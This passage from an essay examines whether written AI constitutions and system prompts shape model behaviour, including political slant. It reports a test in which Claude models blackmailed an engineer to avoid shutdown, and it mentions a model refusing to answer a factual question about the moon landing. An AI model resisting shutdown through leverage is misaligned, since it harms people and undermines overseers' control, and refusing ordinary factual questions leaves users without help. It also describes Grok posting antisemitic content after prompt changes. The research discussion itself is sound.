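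Huang and colleagues tested the models' political opinions with the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The public's constitution did not measurably change which political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, the model resembled more. It lowered the model's match with every group by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think the match fell because the model declined to give opinions more often, as principles about being unbiased would encourage.

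This result counts against the claim that Anthropic's wording tilted Claude to the left. If it had, replacing it with principles that both groups of Americans accepted should have made the model relatively more like conservatives. But the test can't rule out that ideas in both constitutions had an effect, and the other stages of training, which were identical, could have given both models the same lean. The test also compared whole constitutions, so a leftward push from one passage could have cancelled out a rightward push from another.

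The wording did affect which questions the models would answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. So the same principles apparently made a model more willing to state scientific conclusions and less willing to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues chose some prompts because they expected the two models to answer them differently, so these examples show that differences exist but can't establish how common they are.

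### Whether models follow what they are trained on

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) tried to provide one by testing trained models on individual principles. The models followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but struggled with principles about what to do. A model might therefore follow "don't volunteer opinions" better than "present the strongest case for each side", even if both are in its constitution. *C3AI* also cites earlier work in which a few general principles made models relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. A principle that mentions contested moral questions may therefore do more to balance answers on abortion than a general one about fairness.

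The newer methods can have large effects, at least on other kinds of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models in invented scenarios where an AI can do something plainly wrong to reach its goal. In one, the AI learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and can blackmail him. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was specifically about blackmail.

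Training the model on the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training it only to copy that behaviour. Across three such tests, training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on the conversations in which Claude advises people on their own dilemmas reduced it to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth of the text that the direct examples needed for the same result. Leaving out the last step, in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit the constitution, raised the rate to 19%.

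That last comparison is the strongest evidence that the text itself contributes something, because the step consists of checking a reply against the text. But Claude might have improved the replies almost as much if simply told to make them wiser. Kutasov and colleagues also say that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. To show that a particular passage matters, someone would have to train one model on the constitution as written and another on a version with that passage changed.

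Nobody has published such a test of the political passages. A developer could replace Anthropic's paragraph on even-handedness with one that tells the model to share its opinions freely, generate new documents from each version, and train two copies of a small model. Paired prompts would show whether the models treat the two sides differently. If they don't, the paragraph states a policy but has little effect of its own.

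Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on a test's scenarios improved the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Their better methods improved behaviour more broadly, but they tried these methods on a limited set of dangers.

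Poor generalization would be easy to miss in politics, because most tests of even-handedness have models write essays, arguments or jokes. A model could learn to write balanced essays and still favour one side's sources when a user asks it to research a housing policy and email a summary to colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap, in which models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public.

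The improvements in behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning, but this is only weak evidence that values learned from a constitution are hard to remove. The reinforcement learning in that experiment was aimed at harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Training on coding or sales tasks would be a harder test. So would training on a rival constitution, which would show how difficult it would be to replace the values if a developer changed its mind.

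### Microsoft's draft

A constitution can affect a model only if the developer has used it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft means it to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

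Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft can't explain anything Microsoft's models did that autumn. If one of them had accepted a shutdown order in October, its behaviour would have matched the text, but the text would not have caused it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents raise the same problem to a lesser degree, because a company may write down what its models already do.

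The delay also lets researchers test Microsoft's present models for political slant and obedience to human control, then repeat the tests on the first models trained with the code. To separate the code's effect from other changes between the two generations, Microsoft would have to train a second version of the new models without the code.

### Grok's system prompts

A system prompt doesn't have this timing problem, because it takes effect at once. In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions produced three political incidents, which together provide a rough before-and-after test.

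| 2025 | Instruction | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Mentioned the instruction in its visible reasoning | An employee added it without asking anyone |
| May | Give a specific response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects | Someone made an unauthorized change |
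| July | Don't shy away from politically incorrect claims; also, older lines about not fearing to offend | Posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler | An update accidentally restored the older lines |

The May incident is the clearest example. Grok began inserting South African politics into conversations about baseball soon after the prompt changed, and it stopped once xAI reversed the change. Few other causes could start and stop within a day. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders could compare a dated text with Grok's answers.

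The July incident is harder to interpret. Most commentators blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added a couple of days before the worst posts and then deleted. But xAI said an update had accidentally reactivated older instructions for 16 hours. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. This is the right method, since changing one line at a time separates causes that occurred together, but the company gave no figures.

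The explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that copies the tone of extremist posts will sound extremist. It also suits xAI, because it presents a deliberate policy as a technical fault. The deliberate line and the older ones encourage similar behavior, and both may have contributed. The incident showed that a published prompt may not include everything a model receives.

Whether the effects were intended depends on whose intentions we mean. Whoever wrote the February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump almost certainly wanted Grok to be kinder to them. The claim that xAI's leadership wanted this is an allegation. The May change also matched Musk's interests, since he had often spoken about the treatment of white South Africans, but an employee could have made it to please him without being ordered to. Two unapproved political edits in three months are better evidence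 of weak controls than of a plan. The antisemitism in July was probably emergent, since it embarrassed xAI and the company apologized for it.

All three behaviours disappeared quickly after xAI changed the instructions. This is strong evidence against lock-in for anything that exists only in a system prompt, because xAI could remove it in minutes. The reversals are not evidence about slants in the trained model. If anything, xAI's repeated use of prompts suggests that it found those slants harder to change.

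### Who should write the text

Some critics object to a company-written constitution whatever its contents. A few people at Anthropic decide how a model with a huge number of users should treat abortion, elections and its own obedience, and which questions count as contested. Those users can't vote on the text or appeal against it, and the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. On this view, who writes the constitution is a political matter even if every sentence is fair, just as people may object to an unelected official whose decisions they like. People made the same complaint about Robert Moses's parks and roads as a whole, quite apart from his bridges.

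Defenders can answer that somebody has to decide how a model behaves, even if the company publishes nothing, and that a written text makes the decision easier to criticize. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Dissatisfied users can also switch to another company's model if it follows different rules.

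The critics are right that it matters politically who writes a constitution, but that is a separate issue from whether the model has a political slant, because a company could write a text that produces no slant. An objection to authorship needs evidence about who controls the text, such as who can amend it and whether anyone outside the company can block a change, and tests of a model's answers can't provide that evidence.

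Public drafting is the obvious remedy. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair procedure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that collective drafting is a form of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. That objection understates the safeguard in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where a principle needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each of the two groups that software found among the participants. But the safeguard protected only those two groups, so a small religious minority spread across both would have had no veto.

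Requiring broad agreement has its own political effect, because it tends to leave out whatever people disagree about most. The resulting text can include instructions to be honest and balanced, but it will give a model little guidance on how to act when free speech conflicts with protection from insults. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles and acknowledged that such choices will need much more human input.

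The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also kept a good deal of control. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and limited the list to 95 ideas because the company's own constitution had that many. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot couldn't do that. Now that AI agents can send emails, the same proposal would be a serious political question, and whoever moderated the list would decide whether the public could vote on it.

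Microsoft has opened its draft to public consultation, according to Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page. This gives people less power than a vote because the company chooses which comments to accept, though anyone can compare the draft with the final version. Neither approach settles whom to ask. Huang and colleagues consulted only Americans and warned that other publics might choose differently. Companies sell the same models in countries where people disagree with Americans about guns, religion and the role of the state.
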